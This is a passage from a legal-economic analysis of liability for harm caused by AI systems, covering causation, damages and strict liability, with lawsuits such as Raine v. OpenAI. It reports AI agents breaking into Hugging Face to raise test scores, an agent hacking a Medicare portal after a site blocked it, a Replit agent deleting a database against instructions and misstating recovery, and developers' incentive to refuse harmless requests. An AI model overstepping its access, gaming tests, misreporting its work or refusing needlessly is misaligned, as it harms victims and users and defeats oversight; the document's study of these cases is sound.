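In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may already shield AI developers from some claims. It protects online platforms from liability for content that other people provide. De Chiara and colleagues describe its application to AI as unclear. A model learns from material that other people wrote, but it produces false statements itself.

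Two Senate bills would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products, let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings, and restrict contract terms that limit this liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model, and the protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

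De Chiara and colleagues' model helps assess a shield of this kind. In it, a professional decides whether to use an AI system and whether to make the effort to check its answer. If she is liable for any harm to her client, she checks whenever checking is worthwhile, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy because nobody can see what it spends. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but the professional has less reason to check.

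The paper concludes that holding the professional liable is better than holding the developer liable only when her checking is essential and she wouldn't do it otherwise. Once the technology is accurate enough without supervision, the developer should be liable. Before that point, a more accurate system can lead professionals to stop checking when they still should. Better checking can also do harm, because the developer may respond by investing less.

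The paper also considers making the developer liable only if the professional has done her checking. This leaves fewer situations in which she alone should be liable, but a court would have to establish whether she had checked.

The result would change if safety work were verifiable. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found that making users liable can be enough if the users can pay damages and can see what the manufacturer invests in safety. A hospital that expected to pay for a model's mistakes would then choose the better-tested model and accept its higher price. The RISE Act's publication requirement would make safety work more visible, but developers would be describing their own models, and their accounts would have the same weaknesses as system cards.

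### The case against product liability

Some economists doubt that product liability is worth its cost. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made the best-known argument in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They accept that liability can make products safer, make prices reflect risk and compensate victims. But they argue that for widely sold products, other institutions already provide most of these benefits, because companies that sell dangerous products lose customers, regulators impose safety standards, and many victims have insurance.

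Lawsuits are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that legal and administrative costs come to about a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. They review research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and find little evidence that liability reduced accidents.

The $10 billion example can illustrate their argument. Suppose victims recover all their losses and legal costs equal the compensation. Once the developer has done the safety work, legal costs average $100 million a year. If the developer did the work only because it was liable, society gains $200 million from the work and loses $100 million to legal costs. If it would have done the work anyway, the $100 million is wasted.

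John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that the evidence from three industries is too thin to support such a broad conclusion. They also argued that lawsuits reveal dangers that markets and regulators often miss, and that people injured by a defective product have a claim to redress from its maker, whether or not this deters anyone else.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for AI, because they accept that liability is more useful when customers can't recognise a product's risks and regulation is weak. Buyers of frontier AI can judge some of its output, but rarely the safety work behind it. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, far less than the $200 million cost of the work in the example. The European Commission has much greater powers, so the case for adding liability is weaker in the EU if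 the Commission uses them.

Regulators also have to know what to require. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act for demanding complete and error-free data, which they considered incompatible with how machine learning works. They also doubted that people could supervise systems that produce too many results to examine individually. They proposed liability as the main tool instead, because a company that knows it will be liable for a breach has to understand what went into its system and how to retrain it. This assumes the company can find the fault. If it can't, liability might lead it to delay a risky release, but also to withdraw a useful product.

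## Proving that an AI system caused the harm

The developer in the previous section would spend $200 million a year on safety work that prevents an average loss of $400 million if victims could recover everything they lost. If only three claims in ten succeed, the work saves the developer $120 million a year in damages, which is less than it costs, so a developer that cares only about damages will not do it.

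Harm such as a death or a lost database is easy to verify, but a claim can still fail because the claimant must also prove that a fault in the AI system caused the harm.

### Raising damages to offset failed claims

The punitive damages that Chen and colleagues recommend could restore the incentive. If three in ten claims succeed, each subscriber who lost $10,000 and won their claim would have to receive about $33,300 to bring the developer's average saving back to $400 million.

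American courts rarely award extra damages to make up for cases that victims fail to prove. They usually require reprehensible conduct, such as malice or fraud, and a developer whose faults are hard to prove may not have acted that way. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation, paid on top of it, could offset a success rate of one in ten among victims' claims, but not a lower one. Many European countries do not allow punitive damages.

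A court would also have to know the success rate, and nobody does, because most victims who can't prove their case never bring one. Higher damages also make mistakes more expensive, since a developer that loses a case it should have won would pay more than three times the harm. In the $10 billion example, the developer would owe $33 billion, which it might be unable to pay.

### Why proof fails

AI models choose words partly at random, so a dangerous answer may not appear again. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one of every thousand replies to a certain question, and a patient who received one of those replies did not keep the conversation. If his lawyer asks the same question 100 times, she has less than a 10% chance of seeing the error.

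The developer may also have withdrawn the model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the case of Bowen Wan, whose parents allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine. She reportedly died on 12 February 2026, and the next day OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model she had used, from its consumer app. Her epilepsy might have killed her anyway, since the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also kill patients who take their medicine. But the complaint says the level of the drug in her body was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. That would link her death more closely to the missed doses, though the family would still have to prove that she stopped taking the drug because of ChatGPT.

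When harm appears late, other causes may have contributed to it. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. To win, he may have to show that without the advice he would have seen a doctor weeks earlier, and what the doctor would have found.

Several firms may have built or configured the system. Suppose a clinic's booking program, which runs on a frontier model, cancels an urgent appointment. The clinic may have configured the program badly, the software company may have given the model bad instructions, or the model may have failed to follow good ones. If these explanations are equally likely, the patient can't show that any one firm was more likely than not at fault, as American civil cases usually require.

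The developer often holds the evidence. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. She had to ask a court for his conversations, and the judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers copies, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports.

Some harms can be detected only in statistics. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's users would die of a certain illness in any year, and slightly bad advice raises the number to 1,300. The chatbot has caused 300 deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 1,300 is only 23%. If every family has to prove that the chatbot was more likely than not the cause, all 1,300 claims fail. Discrimination poses a similar problem. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes recruitment software, after employers that used it rejected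 him for more than 100 jobs. A single rejection is little evidence of bias, so such cases usually depend on comparing many applicants.

The same standard of proof can remove the incentive for worthwhile safety work. Suppose some work costs $100 million a year and cuts the risk of the $10 billion harm from 5% to 3%. The work prevents an average loss of $200 million. But if the developer skips it and the harm occurs, there is only a 40% chance that the work would have prevented the harm, so a victim who has to prove that it would have will lose.

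Courts have occasionally relaxed this standard. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women said that a drug their mothers took during pregnancy had injured them, but they could not identify which company had made it. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. Similarly, a court could give each of the 1,300 families 23% of its loss, which would cost the developer about as much as compensating 300 families in full. The comparison is imperfect because the manufacturers had sold the same drug, while chatbots differ from one another and from one version to the next.

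### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. Adam's conversations with ChatGPT exist in writing, but the two sides dispute whether he would have lived if it had behaved differently.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to hide his intentions from his family. According to Orlins, in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, it also states that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags are good evidence that OpenAI could have known about the danger, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused the harm, because the monitoring could detect a danger that ChatGPT did not create.

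OpenAI blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and his breach of its terms, which prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports the company's claims that Adam had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people he turned to had ignored him, and that he had increased his dose of a medicine he believed made him worse. OpenAI also points out that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using the chatbot as OpenAI had programmed it to work. The conversations OpenAI submitted are under seal, so outsiders can't judge whether its selection or the family's is more representative.

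California law requires families to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the harm, not that it was the only cause. A jury can still reduce damages by the user's share of the fault. Suppose families have a 60% chance of proving causation, and juries assign half of the fault to the user on average. The developer's expected payment is then 30% of the harm.

The Raines' case against OpenAI is still undecided. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped it with 11 similar suits against the company and suspended all 12 until a judge was appointed to manage them. OpenAI had supported this, and the Raines had opposed it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more suits that October and expect them to join the group.

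Coordination lets the families share the cost of gathering evidence about ChatGPT's design, but each must still prove the cause of its own loss. Some may find this easier than the Raines will. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the parents' claim that police found no history of mental illness or family conflict and identified their son's long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor. If that account is accurate, OpenAI will have fewer other explanations to offer for his death.

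One set of chatbot conversations can raise a separate question of causation for each death. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, and the two estates sued separately. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed both cases to continue. He reasoned that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

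Juries sometimes accept that a digital product damaged someone's mental health. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who sued Meta and other social media companies over the addictive design of their platforms.

### Rules that make proof easier

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

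Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the defect typically leads to that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Disclosure rules and a presumption of causation could affect manufacturers' safety work by making claims more likely to succeed. Suppose claimants have a 60% chance of proving a defect and then a 50% chance of proving causation, so three claims in ten succeed. If disclosure raises the chance of proving a defect to 75%, and manufacturers rebut the presumption of causation in one case in five, six claims in ten succeed.

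| Rules in force | Defect established | Causation established | Claims that succeed | Developer's saving from the $200 million of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 50% | 30% | $120 million |
| Disclosure | 75% | 50% | 37.5% | $150 million |
| Presumption of causation | 60% | 80% | 48% | $192 million |
| Both | 75% | 80% | 60% | $240 million |

With these numbers, the developer does the work only if both rules are in force. The real effect is unknown because the directive's rules are so new.

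American claimants can already demand many documents before trial. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that companies may have to hand over records of design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments, even in cases they eventually win. Such records can help prove negligence. Kierans and colleagues recall a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio. Few tugboats had one, but the court reasoned that a radio cost very little compared with the cargo. A developer may therefore be negligent even if its rivals test their models just as lightly.

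California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not help plaintiffs prove causation, and it expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's fault. OpenAI's defence in *Raine* concerns Adam's conduct, so AB 316 would not prevent it.

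AB 316 also doesn't settle what a developer owes when a user commits a crime. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports the company's arguments that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. Kierans and colleagues favour the approach of nuclear law, under which operators remain liable for harm that intruders cause if the plant's security was inadequate.

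Public authorities can sometimes avoid the problem of individual causation. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and according to Bernard and Hendrix, they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. A state that sues over deceptive statements usually doesn't have to prove that the product injured a particular person, but it does have to prove that the statements were misleading, which again depends on evidence about the safety work.

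All these rules work better if the records survive. The EU's AI Act will require companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for harm that takes years to appear, and the requirement mostly doesn't cover ordinary chatbot conversations. Incident reports like those Illinois requires could help with harms that show up only in statistics, because a regulator can compare cases that each look like bad luck to the victim.

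Keeping logs also reduces users' privacy. In 2025 a court hearing a copyright suit by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, and the company objected that this broke its commitments to them. But a developer that is allowed to delete everything can destroy evidence against it. A presumption against developers that fail to keep required logs would reduce the incentive to do so.

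### Sharing liability between maker and user

Many AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision, and both can contribute to the harm. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) models a manufacturer that chooses how accurate to make such a system and a professional who decides whether to buy it. The system predicts a fact, such as whether a patient has cancer. The professional can then make an effort, which nobody else can observe, to judge what follows from that fact, such as whether the patient would benefit from intensive treatment.

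If the professional knows how good the system is, making her liable for all the harm is enough, as in Hay and Spier's work. But people often trust automated advice too much, and when she overestimates the system's accuracy, the manufacturer can save money on quality without losing the sale. Making the manufacturer liable instead removes the professional's reason to use her judgement, much as in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

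Suppose a doctor's judgement takes effort worth $40 per scan and prevents $100 of harm on average. Better development of the AI system costs its manufacturer $50 per scan and prevents $80 of harm. The doctor trusts the system so completely that she would not pay more for the better version.

| Who pays for the harm | Doctor uses her judgement | Manufacturer improves the system |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | Yes | No |
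| The manufacturer | No | Yes |
| Each pays half | Yes | No |
| The manufacturer if the system is below a required standard, otherwise the doctor | Yes | Yes |

No fixed split works here because the doctor has to bear at least 40% of the harm to make the effort worthwhile and the manufacturer at least 62.5%, which adds up to more than 100%. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, quality varies by degree, so the best split improves the system but may leave it short of the ideal. The rule in the last row, a form of negligence, generally achieves the ideal.

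That rule requires a court to know how good the system should have been and how good it was, so the court needs evidence about the manufacturer's work as well as proof of the harm. The model also assumes a single manufacturer. Obidzinski and Oytana cite research by Miceli and Segerson which found that holding the producer strictly liable is best when sellers compete and customers misjudge the risk.

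Contracts can override how the law divides liability. If a hospital compensates a patient and then seeks a contribution from the developer, a cap in their contract may limit the amount the hospital can recover to a year's fees.

### When logs make causation easier to trace

Causation is sometimes easier to trace in software than in medicine, where a patient's age or earlier illness may also explain the harm. An AI agent that works on a company's computers can leave a record of every instruction it received and every command it ran. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, reported that an agent made by Replit had deleted his company's live database despite instructions not to change anything. The agent also wrongly said that the data could not be restored, so an agent's own account is a poor substitute for the computer's records.

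Investigators can also repeat the event. Suppose they run the task 1,000 times with the same model, the same instructions and a copy of the company's system, and the agent deletes records in 50 runs. If it does so in only 5 of another 1,000 runs with a safeguard that the developer had left out, there is about a 90% chance that the safeguard would have prevented the original deletion. Medical cases don't allow this kind of test, because a doctor can't treat the same patient 1,000 times. Random variation makes a single answer hard to reproduce, but this matters less when investigators can measure how often a failure occurs.

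Proving that an AI agent caused harm requires the developer to preserve the exact version of the model, and someone other than the agent to control the log of its actions. METR had access to agents' messages and reasoning when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but most victims have no such access. Even a complete log may leave responsibility open, because it can prove that an agent deleted a database without settling whether the customer should have given the agent permission to delete it.

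Being able to rerun an AI system helps least when the harm depends on how a person responded to it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) calls the recorded messages in *Raine* and similar cases striking. But investigators can rerun only ChatGPT's side of those conversations, so they can't find out how the user would have responded to different messages.

### Too much caution

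Making claims easier to win also has a drawback, because companies unsure what a court will decide may avoid useful work. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where patients on active duty cannot sue for malpractice but their family members can. When a base hospital closed, its patients moved to civilian hospitals, where everyone could sue. By comparing how care changed for each group, they estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5%, with no measurable harm to their health.

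This suggests that the threat of lawsuits leads doctors to provide some care that does little good. It does not show that liability is useless, because military doctors still answer to their superiors and to professional bodies, and a study may miss rare harms.

An AI developer that fears lawsuits can run more tests or add warnings, much as a doctor might order an unnecessary scan. It can also train its model to refuse requests. A needless refusal is more like a surgeon turning away a risky patient, and Frakes and Gruber's estimate covers only the care that patients received, so it leaves out those whom doctors turned away.

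Refusals cost the developer little. Suppose answers to a group of health questions are worth $500,000 to users and cause $100,000 of harm, so they are clearly worth giving. But subscribers pay the same whatever they ask, and few cancel over one refusal, so the developer earns only $20,000 more by answering. It will refuse if it expects to pay for more than a fifth of the harm. If three claims in ten succeed, the developer will refuse these questions, even though that success rate was too low to make the $200 million of safety work profitable.

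Damages do not correct needless refusals, since someone who suffers because a chatbot refused to help will rarely have a claim. Competition may partly correct them, because a user sees a refusal at once and can ask a rival's model, whereas a patient can't tell that a scan was unnecessary. Researchers can also measure needless refusals. Röttger and colleagues (2023) built a test called XSTest from 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

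Refusals are harder to judge on subjects where an answer might do harm. Thubron reports that after the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, and a month later it relaxed other restrictions on mental health. The rule for minors may prevent a death like Adam's, but it may also turn away a teenager who would not have spoken to anyone else.

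## Harms to people outside the contract

Proposition 1 leaves out third parties, so even a fully informed buyer dealing with an honest seller may choose a service that harms them.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent for a job worth 10 to it. A lightly tested agent costs the developer 2, and a thoroughly tested one costs 6. Both can do the job, but the lightly tested agent also causes an average of 7 in damage to other people's computers.

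| | Lightly tested agent | Thoroughly tested agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the job to the buyer | 10 | 10 |
| Cost to the developer | 2 | 6 |
| Damage to third parties | 7 | 0 |
| Gain to buyer and developer together | 8 | 4 |
| Gain to everyone | 1 | 4 |

The company will buy the lightly tested agent because it is cheaper, and proof of which agent it received would not change that choice. Making the developer liable to the company wouldn't help either, since the agent did the job. But if the developer has to compensate the owners of the damaged computers, the lightly tested agent costs the developer 9 in total, and the thoroughly tested one becomes cheaper to sell.

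*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) shows that better knowledge of the harm may not change the developer's choice either. In the paper's model, one developer sells an algorithm to N households, and its use harms every household and the developer equally. A household buys if its own benefit exceeds the price, since refusing would not protect it from the effects of other people's use. A small trial reveals exactly how harmful the algorithm is. The developer then releases it if u ≥ φ², where u measures the benefit and φ² the harm to one person. Society gains only if u ≥ (N + 1)φ². With a million households, the developer might release an algorithm whose total harm was a million times its benefit.

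That figure is so extreme because nobody in the basic model can sue and the developer has no reputation to lose. Guerreiro and colleagues find that making the developer fully liable for the harm corrects its choice, provided it can pay. Requiring a regulator's approval before release is not enough, because developers still design algorithms that are too risky.

The same problem arises with the safety work that costs $200 million a year and prevents an average loss of $400 million. If 60% of the harm falls on people with no enforceable claim, the work saves the developer only $160 million in damages even if every customer recovers in full. A developer that cares only about damages will not do it.

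### Why third parties can't bargain for safety

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase pointed out that people can sometimes bargain to prevent a harm they have no legal right to stop. The third parties in this example would gain $240 million a year from the safety work, and would need to add only $40 million to the developer's own savings to make the work worthwhile. If 100 million people shared the risk equally, each could pay 40 cents for protection worth $2.40.

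Nobody will collect those 40 cents. Most of the people at risk don't know it, and finding them would cost more than they would contribute. Anyone who refused to pay would get the same protection as those who paid. Contributors also couldn't tell whether the developer had done the work, so they would be buying a credence good.

### What a third party can claim

Third parties are better off than customers in one respect, because a $100 cap on damages in a developer's terms doesn't bind someone who never accepted them. But a third party still needs a legal basis for a claim, and the European directive on defective products doesn't give companies one.

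Negligence is the most obvious basis for liability, but the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that it demands too little of AI developers. A claimant has to identify an established precaution the developer failed to take and prove that it would have prevented the injury. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether he should have made the trip or driven such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released a poorly understood model at all. If a criminal got around the model's safeguards and used it for a huge internet scam, a developer that had done the standard safety work would probably owe nothing. Weil thinks this would be true even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

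He proposes that courts treat the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Anyone who engages in such an activity is strictly liable for the foreseeable harm that makes the activity dangerous, however careful they were.

Strict liability can change whether a developer releases a model, as well as the precautions it takes first. Suppose that after the $200 million of safety work, a model still has a 1% chance each year of causing the $10 billion harm, all of it to third parties, for an average loss of $100 million a year. If the developer earns only $60 million a year from the model after its other costs, and customers gain nothing beyond what they pay, waiting for a safer design would be better overall. A developer liable only for negligence will release the model anyway, because it has taken every precaution a court would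 require. A strictly liable developer would lose an average of $40 million a year by releasing it, so it will wait.

Weil uses similar reasoning to answer the objection that strict liability would stifle innovation. He says it discourages a release only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when developers should be cautious. But this is true only if developers can charge for most of the benefits. If the same model also gave the public $500 million worth of free medical information and the developer still earned only $60 million, strict liability would block a release that did far more good than harm.

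Courts may also hesitate to extend the rule to AI. In the American Law Institute's summary, the rule covers only activities that are not in common use and that pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Many people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models, so whether the activity is in common use could depend on which of the two a court considers.

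The requirement of physical harm would exclude many losses from AI failures. Negligence law has a similar limit. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles lost income when a long gas leak drove residents from their homes. The California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims for purely financial losses, partly because it saw no clear way to limit such liability. Under that rule, a shop might be unable to sue a developer whose agent disabled the shop's payment provider.

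The payment provider would have a better chance of compensation, because American anti-hacking laws let the owner of a computer system claim some financial losses, including the cost of responding to a break-in. But these laws usually require someone to have gained access knowingly or intentionally, and a developer may not have known what its agent was doing.

Some harms are too diffuse or indirect to support any of these claims. Weil doubts that anyone could sue over AI-generated misinformation in an election. He also thinks nobody could sue a developer whose published research helped a careless rival catch up.

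### When a customer does the harm

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier examined who should pay when a customer uses a product to harm someone else. Their argument for making only customers liable is strongest when customers can pay for the harm. Verifiability is valuable in this case. If the company in the first example had to pay for the damaged computers, it would want proof that it had received the thoroughly tested agent.

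Customers who can't pay for the harm they cause have less reason to care about safety. Hay and Spier conclude that if such customers are otherwise alike, the manufacturer should pay whatever part of the damages they can't. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 per customer and reduces the average harm to third parties from $10 to $3. A manufacturer that must pay the damages has a reason to add the safeguard, even if its customers wouldn't pay extra for it.

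| Who pays for the harm | Customer's saving from the safeguard | Developer's saving | Is the $2 safeguard worthwhile for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer, who can pay all of it | $7.00 | $0 | Yes |
| The customer, who can pay only a fifth of it | $1.40 | $0 | No |
| The customer pays a fifth and the developer pays the rest | $1.40 | $5.60 | Yes |

When some customers are more harmful than others, making the developer liable can drive away harmless ones. Suppose one customer in 1,000 does $10,000 of harm that he can't pay for, and the developer can't tell who it will be. Paying for that harm adds $10 to the developer's average cost of serving a customer. When the price rises, some harmless customers will leave, even though they were willing to pay more than it costs to serve them. Hay and Spier therefore find that it can be better to leave liability with customers alone, even if some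 can't pay in full.

An AI developer can sometimes reduce this problem by monitoring customers and refusing dangerous requests. Weil notes that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. However, a developer can't watch how people use an open-weight model on their own computers.

Monitoring can also produce evidence that a developer knew about a danger. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). American law doesn't usually require anyone to control what another adult does. But in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists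 must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. A court could apply a similar rule to a developer that reads such threats, though a chatbot company knows much less about most users than a therapist does about a patient.

States can make broader claims than most victims. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 over claims that ChatGPT spurs young people to commit crimes, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026). PPC Land's *florida sues openai and sam altman over chatgpt public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint combines negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

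### The Hugging Face breach

In the best-known incidents of 2026, the developers were running their own models internally, so there was no buyer who could have verified anything or claimed under a contract.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get information that would raise their scores on a test. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports Hugging Face's findings that the agents reached five customer datasets but did not affect other models, applications or software packages. The victims therefore included Hugging Face, which had to investigate and contain the attack, and some of its customers.

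Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own AI system and used another model to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. This gave it strong evidence of the harm, but OpenAI held the records that linked the harm to a particular developer. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI discovered its agents' role only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI had learned of it.

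Jacobs notes in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment. If they are right, Hugging Face might have a better negligence claim than the victim of a hidden disposition, because isolating a dangerous test is an established precaution. But its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. He asked OpenAI to publish complete records of the agents' activity and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. Constantin (2026) reported in late July, in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, that OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

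The first lawsuit came from an organisation that the agents had not attacked. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. It did not ask for damages. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports its allegation that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". This wording is meant to meet the anti-hacking law's knowledge requirement. The complaint also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted on their own. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

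The organisation says it has the right to sue because it diverted staff and money to deal with the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss as grounds to sue in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), but OpenAI can dispute whether the attack forced the organisation to spend anything.

A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers in August, according to the Iowa Attorney General, and members of a US Senate subcommittee began an inquiry in September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a considerable number of people, and that the company misled the public about its safety. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face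 hack* reports.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

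The deterrent effect of that penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, or 0.2% of the cost of the safety work in the example. If it instead found that each entity had misled a million Californians, the maximum would be $5 billion, though judges can impose less. Neither California nor the non-profit is seeking damages on behalf of Hugging Face, and as of mid-November no court had ruled on California's claims.

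### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured evaluations since April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). A malicious software package from one model also ran on 15 systems. The public account of the cause comes from Anthropic itself.

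The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's view that the non-profit's case against OpenAI appeared to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. If so, nobody had publicly sued Anthropic over its models' breaches by the end of September.

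In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when a government website blocked its access to some information. The agent then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and the portal's operators did not notice the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. The agencies that had to investigate probably bore most of the harm.

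OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs and had documented it by 12 August. It notified the agency responsible on 10 September by emailing a public tip-off address, and staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

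The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for the Medicare hack and set up an Australian task force. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. No court has tested that conclusion, and several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution.

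In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans to create an AI regulator and require developers to report breaches. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it will also consider a new offence for companies that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by their models. That offence would be close to negligence, so it might not apply to a developer that took every known precaution but released a dangerous model anyway.

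A duty to report could matter more than a new offence, because victims can't claim for a breach they don't know about. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome such a duty and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

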